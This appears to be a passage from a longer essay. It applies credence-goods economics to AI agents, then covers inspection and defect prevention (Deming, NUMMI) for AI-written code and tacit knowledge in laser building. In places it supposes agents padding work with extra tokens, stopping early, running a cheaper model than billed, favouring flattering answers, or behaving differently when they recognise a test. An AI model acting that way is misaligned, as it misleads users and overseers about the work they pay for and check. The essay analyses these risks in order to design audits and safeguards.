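In a study by Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), *Health Services as Credence Goods*, a man with early tooth decay visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in Switzerland and asked each for a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a cost estimate. The decay had not gone beyond the enamel, the tooth's outer layer. Under Swiss guidelines a dentist should not drill and fill such a tooth, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed, but 50 of those he visited (28%) recommended fillings.

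The unnecessary treatment would have cost 535 Swiss francs on average, then about $550. All the dentists had the same x-ray, but those who recommended treatment proposed from one to six fillings each, in 13 different teeth overall. Dentists who could see patients sooner were more likely to recommend fillings. The chance fell by more than a percentage point for each extra day a patient had to wait for the next appointment, which suggests that money played a part. The disagreement over which teeth to fill suggests that some dentists may simply have been wrong.

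Dental treatment is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it was needed or done well. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. A buyer can judge a shirt in the shop and a wine after opening the bottle, but a patient with a new filling never finds out whether the tooth would have been fine without it. Much of the work people give AI agents is similar. Someone who asks an AI agent to review a contract they can't evaluate themselves will not know whether the review was any good.

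### Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging

A seller who knows more than the buyer can cheat in three ways. Overtreatment, which the dentists proposed, means doing more than the buyer needs. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller did. The dental study covers only overtreatment, because the researchers thought it unethical to have a patient go without treatment he needed.

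Taxi rides let researchers measure overcharging separately. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on 348 rides along 16 routes in Athens. The passengers worked in groups of three, taking separate taxis to the same destination at almost the same time. One gave the destination in Greek and said nothing else. Another added, in Greek, that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English. Fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver could expect a Greek visitor to know the fare rules but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither. Hidden GPS devices recorded each route, and the researchers used the recordings to calculate the correct fare.

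*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) found that taxi drivers took both foreign and Greek visitors on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals, but overcharged only the foreigners much more often. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of such experiments, reports overcharging on 23% of rides for foreigners and 6% for Greek speakers. Overcharging added about €3 to the fare when it happened, while detours added less than €1 on average. Drivers did not overcharge on the other 77% of foreigners' rides, even though they kept every extra euro and were unlikely to see the passenger again.

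Undertreatment is rare in taxis, since the driver has to reach the destination. It was common in a car repair experiment by Schneider, which Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe. He made 91 visits to garages with a car that had a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light, and asked for a thorough inspection. Mechanics made completely unnecessary repairs on about 30% of visits and missed at least one of the prepared faults on about 80%. On some visits he said he was moving away, and on others that he lived nearby and wanted a regular garage. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average inspection fee from $59.75 to $37.70 but did not improve the diagnosis.

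The missed faults are unlikely to be fraud, because a garage can charge for repairing a fault it finds. Schneider acknowledged that he could not rule out incompetence. A later experiment with 61 Austrian computer repair shops dealt with this problem by using a faulty memory module that produced an unmistakable error message. Shops charged an average of €70 when the customer asked for a bill and €129 when the customer said the bill was for an insurer. About two thirds of the difference was for extra time that the shops probably had not worked, and the rest was for unnecessary repairs.

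Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter found a similar effect among taxi drivers in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*. They had some passengers mention that their employer would reimburse them, and these passengers were about 17% more likely to be overcharged. The drivers seem to have expected less resistance from passengers who weren't spending their own money. An employee who uses an AI agent on the company's account also has little reason to question the bill.

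The three problems have rough equivalents in work by AI agents:

| | In the experiments | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment | A filling in a tooth that doesn't need one; a detour | Long reasoning about an easy question; rewriting code that already worked |
| Undertreatment | An inspection that misses a loose battery cable | A weak model on a job that needs a strong one; a search that stops too early |
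| Overcharging | A fare above the official rate; hours nobody worked | A bill for a better model than the one that ran, or for text the model never produced |

### When honest service pays

In 2006, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer combined earlier theories of credence goods into one model. As Kerschbamer and Sutter summarise it, either liability or verifiability is enough for honest and efficient service if the prices are right. Liability obliges the seller to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability means that the buyer can see what the seller did and pays only for that.

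Suppose a car won't start, and the fault is equally likely to be minor or major. A small repair costs the garage $100 and fixes only a minor fault. A large one costs $300 and fixes either. The owner can't tell the faults apart. These numbers are illustrative, and a purely selfish garage would behave as follows:

| Safeguard and prices | If the fault is minor | If the fault is major |
|---|---|---|
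| None; $150 for a small repair, $350 for a large one | Small repair at the large price | Small repair at the large price; the car still won't start |
| Liability; the same two prices | Small repair at the large price | Large repair |
| Liability; $250 for either repair | Small repair | Large repair |
| Verifiability; $150 and $350 | Small repair | Large repair |
| Verifiability; $150 and $450 | Large repair, which is unnecessary | Large repair |

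Liability prevents undertreatment, and a single price removes the reason for the other two kinds of cheating. The garage earns $150 on minor faults and loses $50 on major ones, for an average profit of $50. This works only if the garage cannot turn customers away after finding a major fault. With verifiability, the garage needs to earn the same margin on both repairs, which it does by charging $150 for the small one and $350 for the large one, earning $50 on each. If it charges $450 for the large repair, it earns $150 on that repair and has a reason to recommend it to everybody.

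Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, published in 2011. Sellers set two prices, and buyers decided whether to trade. If a buyer agreed, the seller learned what the buyer needed, chose what to provide and sent the bill. Each group played 16 rounds. In theory, all buyers should have traded when either safeguard was in place, and none should have traded without one.

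Liability worked roughly as predicted. Buyers traded 82% of the time, and the market produced 84% of the possible gains. Verifiability did much worse. Buyers traded 50% of the time and the market produced only 16% of the gains, about the same as with no safeguard at all (45% and 18%).

Kerschbamer and Sutter attribute the failure to the assumption that sellers care only about money. In a later experiment with 128 participants, fewer than a quarter behaved that way. Equal margins make honesty and cheating equally profitable, so a seller who resents the buyer can do harm at no cost. Without safeguards, some sellers served buyers well even though cheating would have earned them more. When 96 car mechanics played the game as sellers, they responded to the safeguards much as students did, though at first they were more inclined to provide unnecessary repairs.

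An AI agent has no profit margin to protect and, as far as anyone knows, feels no resentment. But if its provider earned the same margin however much work the agent did on each job, the provider could also be indifferent to the amount. The agent's training would then determine how much work it did, and if that training had favoured long answers, the user might get a long answer to a short question.

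### What a provider can gain

The Athens drivers who chose the detour also kept the money, whereas an AI agent chooses the steps and its provider keeps the money. The provider can influence those steps on every job at once through training, default settings and which model it assigns to a request.

Providers often charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 producing them. It makes a profit of $1.20 on a job that needs 200,000 tokens. If the agent uses 500,000 instead, the profit rises to $3.00, and the user may take the extra length for thoroughness. A flat monthly fee reverses the incentive. The extra 300,000 tokens would then cost the provider $1.20 and bring in no revenue, so unless it is liable for inadequate work, it gains from undertreatment, such as stopping the agent early or running it on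 a cheaper model.

A provider can also gain by substituting a cheaper model under either arrangement. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) call this moral hazard because the user cannot see which model produced the answer. They cite Cai and others, who concluded that substitution is hard to detect from the answers alone. The 2026 paper does not measure how often providers substitute models. A provider that was caught would risk its reputation, a risk discussed in the case of the Maghribi traders.

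The third possible gain comes from pleasing the customer. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission tests in California, found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. An inspector therefore has a reason to be lenient. An AI provider has a similar reason to reward favorable answers in training if its customers prefer to hear that their business plans are sound.

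Competition may not remove these incentives. When buyers in the 2011 experiment could choose among four sellers and had no safeguards, the average price of the better service fell from 7.3 to 5.7 units and more buyers traded. But undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, and total gains stayed about the same.

### Paying for quality instead of tokens

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) proposes giving the seller a share of the value of the result. The paper calls the seller an agent, but in practice the money would go to the company behind the software. The seller secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens to use. More tokens improve the result, but each adds less than the one before.

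In their model, the quality of the result is

M × (1 − t/a),

where M is the best result the model can achieve, a is the seller's share, and t is the smallest share at which the seller finds it worth producing anything. The buyer keeps the fraction 1 − a of the value. A larger share gets the buyer a better result but leaves less of it for the buyer, and the best compromise is a = √t.

Suppose M is $80 and t is 0.04, so the best share is 20%. The result is then worth $64, of which the buyer keeps $51.20. With a 10% share, the result would be worth $48 and the buyer would keep $43.20, while with a 50% share it would be worth $73.60 but the buyer would keep only $36.80. Even the best share leaves a residual loss of $7.65, since buyer and seller together gain $58.85 after the cost of the tokens, compared with $66.50 if one party both did the work and received all the value.

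The seller's share of the value also affects which model it uses. Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory on pairs of small open-weight models. In one pair, the weaker model answered up to about 50% of a set of maths questions and the stronger one about 82%. At the token prices they assumed, the theory predicted that a seller would use the stronger model only if it received at least 37% of the value. A learning program playing the seller switched to the stronger model at 41%.

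The best contract follows mathematically from the assumed relationship between tokens and quality. The tests were simulations in which programs played both sides, so they do not show how companies would respond. The main version of the model also assumes that the buyer can measure quality for free. This is possible with maths questions that have an answer key, but the difficulty with credence goods is that the buyer cannot judge their quality.

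Saig and colleagues account for the cost of checking. Their buyer first runs a cheap, rough check and then decides whether the result justifies an expensive one. The cost of checking can cancel the gain from better work. Suppose a better model costs the seller $1 more and produces an answer worth $2 more to the buyer, who can only tell which model was used by running a $1 check. The buyer pays $1 for the check and an extra $1 to the seller, which uses up the $2 gain.

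A computer can provably find the best contract efficiently when there are few models or few possible check results. It can also do so when the buyer wants the most expensive model and the two checks are independent. In general, however, even finding a contract close to the best is computationally intractable.

They also applied the idea to existing test data for three older OpenAI models. The first check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the buyer had people compare only the short answers with a reference answer, and paid the seller $0.47 for each one they preferred to the reference and nothing for the other short answers. Long answers earned the seller $0.03 without further checking. If a good answer was worth $2, the buyer gained $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective checking. The calculation let the seller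 choose only the model, but a real seller who knew the rule could also change the length of its answers.

### Errors from which nobody profits

An AI agent that misreads a tax rule may produce a report as confident as one from an agent that read it correctly. The user can't tell whether a mistake came from the provider using a weaker model to save money or from the limits of the best model available. Better contracts help discourage providers from using weaker models, but they do little about the best model's limits beyond giving the provider a reason to improve its models. The older remedies for credence goods also differ in which of these two problems they address.

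### Second opinions

A second opinion can reveal a mistake as well as a fraud. Two dentists drawn at random from the Swiss sample would both have recommended fillings only about 8% of the time. Mentioning another opinion seems to help less. The test patient told some dentists he had sent his x-ray to an internet service for a diagnosis, and Gottschalk and colleagues found no significant change in their recommendations. In a Chinese experiment they describe, patients who signalled knowledge of antibiotic misuse received a prescription 39% of the time, compared with 64% for other patients. But those patients needed only general knowledge to question a prescription, while the dental patient needed a diagnosis of his own teeth.

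With AI agents, a second opinion costs very little, which makes it tempting to ask another model. How much its agreement is worth depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract allows early cancellation, and each gets 20 wrong. The split between shared and separate mistakes here is illustrative:

| | Independent advisers | Similar models |
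|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 6% | 17% |

The similar models agree more often, so they look more reliable, but when they agree they are wrong almost as often as one model alone, which has a 20% error rate. Copies of the same model, like the shopkeeper and its supervisor in Anthropic's office shop, are the extreme case. Models from different providers may share fewer mistakes, but they can still have learned the same one from the same public text. A user can measure the overlap by giving both models past jobs with known errors and counting the errors both miss.

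A model from another provider may be useful for judging whether a job needed 500,000 tokens, because its provider earns nothing from the first model's bill. This holds even if the two models share some misconceptions. For high-stakes questions, an independent human expert with other sources of knowledge is more useful. The expert should read the original documents before seeing the AI agent's answer. The Swiss researchers similarly had the patient say that he had not yet received the other diagnosis, so that it could not influence the dentist.

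### Separating diagnosis from treatment

A seller who only diagnoses has no reason to recommend unnecessary work. In a Chinese field experiment by Lu, doctors who expected a share of the revenue from a patient's drugs wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected the patient to buy the drugs elsewhere wrote similarly priced prescriptions for both groups.

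A user of AI agents can have one provider's model estimate the size of a job and a different provider's agent carry it out. This takes little extra work if the estimate requires only a short description of the job. It is less practical for a fault in a large program, where the first agent has to read much of the code to find the cause and the second has to read it again. Separating the two roles also doesn't make either agent more competent, so an estimate from a model with no stake in the job can still be wrong.

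### Warranties and proof of work

Liability was the most successful safeguard in the laboratory, and it also covers honest errors. The garage has to make the car run whether its first repair failed through greed or ignorance. The provider of an AI agent could offer a similar warranty by charging only for software repairs that pass the customer's tests. The case of Air Canada's chatbot addresses when a provider is legally liable without such a promise.

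Warranties are hard to write for work whose success is hard to establish. Kerschbamer and Sutter give the example of a repaired car that breaks down a few weeks later, perhaps for an unrelated reason. A program that an AI agent repaired may also fail after someone else changes it. A warranty on a market forecast is of little use if nobody can tell whether the forecast was careless or unlucky.

Proof of work is the weaker safeguard, at least in the laboratory. A mechanic can show the customer the old parts, although Kerschbamer and Sutter note that the parts might come from a different car. The user's own software can log what an AI agent does, much as the GPS devices in Athens recorded taxi routes. The log can show which files the agent opened, but usually not which model the provider ran or how many hidden reasoning tokens that model used.

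### Licences and audits

Licences can keep out people who lack the required training, but they don't guarantee honest service. The taxis in Athens were licensed and their fares regulated, as Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) explain in an earlier version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*. The Swiss dental practices were required to display their price level, but 60% of them did not. Those that did recommended significantly fewer unnecessary fillings, perhaps because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. A licence for an AI agent would have to name a particular version of the model, since an update can change its behaviour. There would also have to be a way to confirm that the licensed version was doing the work.

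Random audits are more promising because they test actual service. Saig and colleagues show that in theory a buyer can make them almost free. A buyer who checks one job in ten and pays $10 for each good result could instead check one in a thousand and pay $1,000. The seller's expected income from good work would stay the same, but the buyer would pay for only a hundredth as many checks. They consider this unrealistic because few sellers would accept almost never being paid. If payments are limited, random checks can still save money, but they are no longer almost free.

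A company could adapt the undercover experiments to test an AI agent. It could plant three known faults in a copy of one of its programs, as Schneider did with his car, and ask the agent for a full review. Missed faults would indicate undertreatment, and changes to code that worked would indicate overtreatment. The company could repeat the test every month without the trips to a garage that Schneider had to make. It should vary the faults and make the job look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. The test would not show whether a missed fault came from a cheaper model or an honest mistake, but the company would know how far to rely on the next review.

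## The Fremont car plant: inspecting finished work or preventing defects

General Motors (GM) closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. Productivity and quality there were among the worst in the company. About a quarter of the workers were absent on a typical day, and the workforce had more than 700 grievances outstanding. The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, which designed the cars and ran the plant. About 85% of the workers NUMMI hired came from the old plant, including the entire union leadership. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), a study based mainly on interviews at NUMMI, reports that within two years the plant was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Absenteeism fell to about 3%.

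John Krafcik, a researcher who had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer, compared it with three other plants in 1986. Adler gives his results:

| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont, 1978 | NUMMI, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours corrected for differences in the cars and equipment | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Consumer Reports reliability index (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

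(Adler's draft misprints the corrected total for Fremont as 48.5, but its two components add up to 29.1.)

NUMMI needed about half as many hours per car as the old plant, or about two-thirds as many after the correction. Krafcik named Toyota's methods "lean production". In *The Industry of Industries in Transition*, the first chapter of their book on these methods, Womack, Jones and Roos claim that lean production takes half the human effort of mass production and results in many fewer defects. The corrected figures for Fremont support a smaller saving in labour, but quality clearly improved, and the reopened plant's cars were almost as reliable as Takaoka's.

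### Stopping the line

NUMMI's president, Kan Higashi, said that no one should be able to pass a defect on to the next person. Workers on the assembly line had a cord to pull whenever they saw a quality problem, and the team leader came to help. If they solved the problem before the next car was due, they pulled the cord again and the line kept moving. Otherwise it stopped. On the final assembly line, workers pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift.

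Checking at the source means checking work where it happens, before anyone builds on it. In NUMMI's stamping department, which pressed the body panels, anyone could repair a faulty part as it came off the line. The department's manager said it scrapped 0.2% of its output, compared with 3% or 4% at a typical GM plant. The line had no inspectors, but nine people made periodic inspections, and the plant also inspected the finished cars.

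Keeping small stocks of parts also helped. The old plant had room for several weeks' supply, while NUMMI kept two days' worth on average. With fewer parts waiting, workers noticed a bad one sooner, before as many others like it had piled up.

Mistake-proofing goes further by making a particular error impossible or immediately obvious. For example, a clamp might have a pin that lets a part fit only the right way round, so the worker doesn't have to remember the correct position and no inspector has to check for the error later.

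These methods depended on managers accepting the interruptions. One union critic told Adler that group leaders had begun restarting the line without asking why someone had stopped it, because their superiors were tracking the lost time. Adler's later interviews suggest this was temporary.

### What else changed at Fremont

Better checks explain only part of NUMMI's improvement over the old plant. NUMMI also cut the number of job classifications for production workers from more than 80 to one. Teams of five to seven people and a leader set their own work methods, which 82 industrial engineers had done before. NUMMI sent 450 team and group leaders to Japan for three weeks of training, and it promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. It also built a car that Toyota was already producing, so most of the design problems had already been fixed.

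The workers also had reasons to cooperate. Many had been unemployed, and some told Adler they still feared another closure. George Nano, the chairman of the union's bargaining committee, agreed that the closure had made people more receptive. But he pointed out that many other plants had laid off workers without improving, because their managers had not changed their approach. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, workers at the old plant had sabotaged quality, so some of the improvement may reflect better labour relations.

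Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026) describes a confidential GM report on the plant. The report attributed NUMMI's results to a management system built on trust, learning and problem-solving, rather than to particular tools. NUMMI did not introduce its changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A company that copied only the cord would have little reason to expect the same results.

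### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who influenced Japanese manufacturing, argued that companies should not depend on inspection for quality. An inspector may catch a faulty car at the end of the line, but the process that caused the fault will keep causing more. The company pays to make the fault, find it and repair it. According to Cartier's notes on the book by Womack and his co-authors, mass-production plants spent 25% of their working hours fixing mistakes.

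Deming also objected to the usual compromise of inspecting a sample from each delivery. He considered this a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective products (Baudin, 2017). Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either everything or nothing.

Let p be the share of items that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item, and k₂ the cost of a defect that gets through. Inspecting an item costs k₁. Not inspecting it costs p × k₂ on average. (The company has to replace a defective item either way, so that cost cancels out.) Inspection therefore pays if

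p > k₁/k₂.

If every item is equally likely to be defective, either all of them are worth inspecting or none are, and inspecting half would apply the worse policy to half the items.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television manufacturer spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and repairing a set with a faulty one cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual share was 0.015%, but the company tested them all, which wasted nearly $18 on each set of 60 circuits. At a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would pay if more than 0.05% of transactions had errors. The actual error rate was 0.1%, so the store was better off checking every transaction.

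The same calculation works for changes an AI agent makes to a program. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a month, each review takes half an hour, and each missed defect takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 0.5/10, or 5%. If 2% of changes are defective, reviewing them all takes 50 hours and prevents 20 hours of repairs. If 15% are defective, the same 50 hours of review prevents 150 hours of repairs.

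### Where the rule's assumptions fail

Deming's rule assumes that the company is inspecting a single kind of part, that a later test will reveal any defective one, and that the defect rate is stable. Even a company that inspects nothing under the rule has to check now and then that the rate hasn't changed.

Factories do this with a control chart, which shows how much the number of defects should vary by chance. If 2% of changes have been defective and a team examines 200 a month, it expects four defects. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above that:

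4 + 3 × √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9.

Ten or more defects would therefore suggest that something has changed. But if the defect rate doubled to 4%, the count would still be below ten in most months.

The defect rate of an AI agent can change suddenly when the provider updates the model or someone rewrites the instructions. It also varies with the task, since an agent that is reliable at correcting labels on a web page may be poor at changing how the program calculates tax. Defects may come in clusters, because an agent that misunderstands a rule can repeat the error in 20 changes. Some defects pass every test and cause trouble only months later, so the team doesn't know k₂ either.

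The simple formula also assumes that inspectors find every defect, but garages overlooked Schneider's prepared faults, and testers approved dangerous commands in Claude Code. Although neither experiment measured code review, both give reason to doubt that a second reviewer will catch most problems.

If a reviewer catches only a share d of the defects, review is worthwhile when p is greater than k₁/(d × k₂). With d at 50%, the threshold in the software example rises from 5% to 10%. If d were 13.6%, the share of Claude Code testers who refused the dangerous command, the threshold would be about 37%. Poor reviewers make review less worthwhile and let more defects through, so the team needs to reduce the number of defects that reach review.

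### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges it. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The study's main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%, though the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

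The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The human share of the checking shrank:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

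The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. Perhaps the company had been reviewing too much, as the television manufacturer had. But these measures leave out undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also seems to have reduced human review because its reviewers were overloaded, not because it had measured a low defect rate. The AI reviewers that took over may share some of the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

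Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. If anything, a project should examine changes more closely when the contributor knows the program less well.

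Extra code also leads to relatively few extra products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They estimate that three generations of AI tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, together led developers to write 17.3 times as many lines of code and make 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases. The figure for releases leaves out any effect of the agents that work alone, which cannot release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use did not.

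Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from one stage to the next to human bottlenecks. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it, so even unlimited code would raise output by only a limited amount. That later work includes reviewing the code, testing the product and preparing it for release. The study does not show how much it would help to speed up review alone.

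### Preventing defects in an AI agent's work

The closest equivalent to mistake-proofing is a narrow permission, such as read-only access to a customer database. A type check is similar. It examines code before the code runs and rejects certain errors, such as adding a date to a price, but it can't detect an incorrect price.

Automated tests are checks at the source, since the agent can run them before other work depends on the change. Suppose that tests take the team in the earlier example 20 hours a month to maintain and reduce the share of defective changes from 15% to 3%. Reviewers catch half of the defects that reach them. The monthly cost of checking and repairs for 100 changes is then:

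| | If a missed defect costs 10 hours | If a missed defect costs 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No tests or review | 150 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Review only | 125 hours | 1,550 hours |
| Tests only | **50 hours** | 620 hours |
| Tests and review | 85 hours | **370 hours** |

These numbers are illustrative, and the defects that tests miss may also be harder for reviewers to find. But the numbers show why a team might stop reviewing changes to an internal report and still review every change to its payment system. Good tests make review of the report unnecessary and review of the payment system more manageable.

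NUMMI kept small stocks of parts, and the same principle applies to delivering code in small batches. A reviewer can follow a short change more easily, and if it fails, there is less to search and undo. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61.

A user can also give an AI agent something like the cord. A worker at NUMMI had to notice a problem before pulling it, but agents often fail to notice problems, so the user should choose stopping conditions that other software can detect, such as the same test failing three times, a change outside the assigned folder or spending above a limit. When one of these conditions is met, the agent would stop and call a person. As at NUMMI, this works only if managers tolerate the delay. A company that judges its engineers by how many pull requests they merge gives them a reason to restart the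 agent without finding out why it stopped.

NUMMI also expected its workers to remove the causes of problems. By 1991, more than 85% took part in its suggestion programme. An AI agent that fixes a defect may make the same mistake again, so someone has to add a test, tighten a permission or clarify an instruction to prevent it. One of NUMMI's managers thought the no-layoff promise was essential to the suggestions, because workers knew their ideas would not lead to layoffs. Programmers who are asked to automate their own reviews might need a similar promise.

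### Design and repeated production

Software engineers may object that car factories are the wrong comparison. Copying a finished program takes almost no work and adds no defects, so writing software is more like designing a car than building thousands of cars. Each change is new, so there is no long run of identical items from which to calculate p.

NUMMI's record gives this objection some support. In 1989 its customers reported 117 problems per 100 cars, well below the industry average of 151. The next year, after the plant introduced a new model, the figure rose to 145, slightly worse than the average of 142. By 1991 it was back at 117. Adler notes that some parts from new suppliers needed refinement. Even a very disciplined factory temporarily lost its stable defect rate when the product changed, and a software team changes its product every day.

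However, work that seems unpredictable often has parts that people can make routine. Skilled maintenance workers at NUMMI asked how anyone could standardise a job when they never knew what would go wrong next. The stamping manager answered that they were describing repairs, which NUMMI wanted to replace with routine maintenance. He said that, as a result, one regular adjustment to the stamping machines now took 33 minutes instead of 75. Toyota's engineers built the castings for their stamping tools to the same dimensions, which he said avoided many mistakes and made their design work more efficient. Some of an AI agent's work is already repetitive, such as updating the same software library in 300 programs or copying figures from invoices.

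Deming's rule still works for jobs like these, as long as the team keeps a separate record for each kind of job and continues to check a few results. In the approach Baudin describes, a factory inspects everything from a new supplier until the results improve, and accepts deliveries from trusted suppliers without inspection. A team could treat each new version of a model as a new supplier.

For original work, the team can't rely on a measured defect rate, but it can still compare the cost of a review with the damage a defect might do. Type checks, permissions, small batches and stop conditions don't depend on a stable defect rate either. The lack of one therefore weakens the formula more than the case for preventing defects, and it weakens the case for inspecting nothing most of all. If an agent changes how a program stores passwords, a competent person should review the change even if the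 last 500 were flawless, because those were different changes and one missed defect could expose every customer's account.

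## Laser builders and new employees: knowledge that is not written down

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. No other laboratory had managed more than about half that pressure, because an electric discharge in dense gas tends to turn into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The device, which became known as the TEA laser, avoided arcs by using very short pulses. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days.

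In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins describes how seven British laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser. No one he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried and their sources included unpublished reports. The laboratories learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed, and the scientists had to phone or visit again.

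Knowing someone who had the facts was not enough to build a working laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

### Why the instructions fell short

The scientists withheld some information because they were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little.

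They left out other details because nobody thought to mention them. Collins gave an example in an interview with Physics Today. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and a scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. A scientist who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

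Even the builders sometimes did not know what mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. The opposite mistake also wasted time and money. A laboratory that passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

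Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use in their work but have not written down, and often cannot. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In all the examples so far, someone could have written the knowledge down once they knew it and were willing to share it. For example, someone could have noted the length of the lead on the diagram.

Collins argued that other knowledge cannot be written down at all. A teacher can write down the rules for solving an equation, such as changing a term's sign when it moves to the other side, but it is much harder to write down how to use the symbol x. It means the same thing in chalk as in print, and the same thing throughout one calculation, but it may stand for something different in the next. A full set of rules for using x would be a list of every past use, which would not tell a student how to use it next time. People learn this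 gradually, as they do a language.

Collins came to believe that an important form of this knowledge belongs to society rather than to any one person, as Taber explains in a review of Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One example is how blunt an employee can be in an email to a customer. No one sets the rule, and it changes over time.

Collins acknowledged that his case suited his argument unusually well, because the laser was new and the work was experimental. He also did not claim that building one from publications was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors.

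### How newcomers learn a job

An employer faces the same problem with every recruit, as the German company did each time a vendor in India replaced its staff. Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, studied how newcomers acquire the knowledge and skills that a role requires. They described six choices an organisation makes, often without planning to:

| Choice | One approach | The other |
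|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Recruits train as a group | Each recruit learns alone |
| Formal or informal | Recruits train apart from the regular staff | Recruits learn on the job |
| Sequential or random | The steps follow a known order | There is no set order |
| Fixed or variable | Recruits know when each stage will end | The timing is open |
| Serial or disjunctive | Someone who has done the job teaches it | The recruit has no predecessor to learn from |
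| Investiture or divestiture | The employer welcomes the recruit's existing character and skills | The employer tries to change them |

Later researchers grouped the first approach to each choice as "institutionalized" socialization. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those whose employers used this approach reported less confusion about their role, less stress and less intention to quit. But they did less to change how the job was done, and they rated their own performance lower than graduates who had learned in a more individual way. An employer who wants new ideas from recruits therefore has some reason not to plan everything for them.

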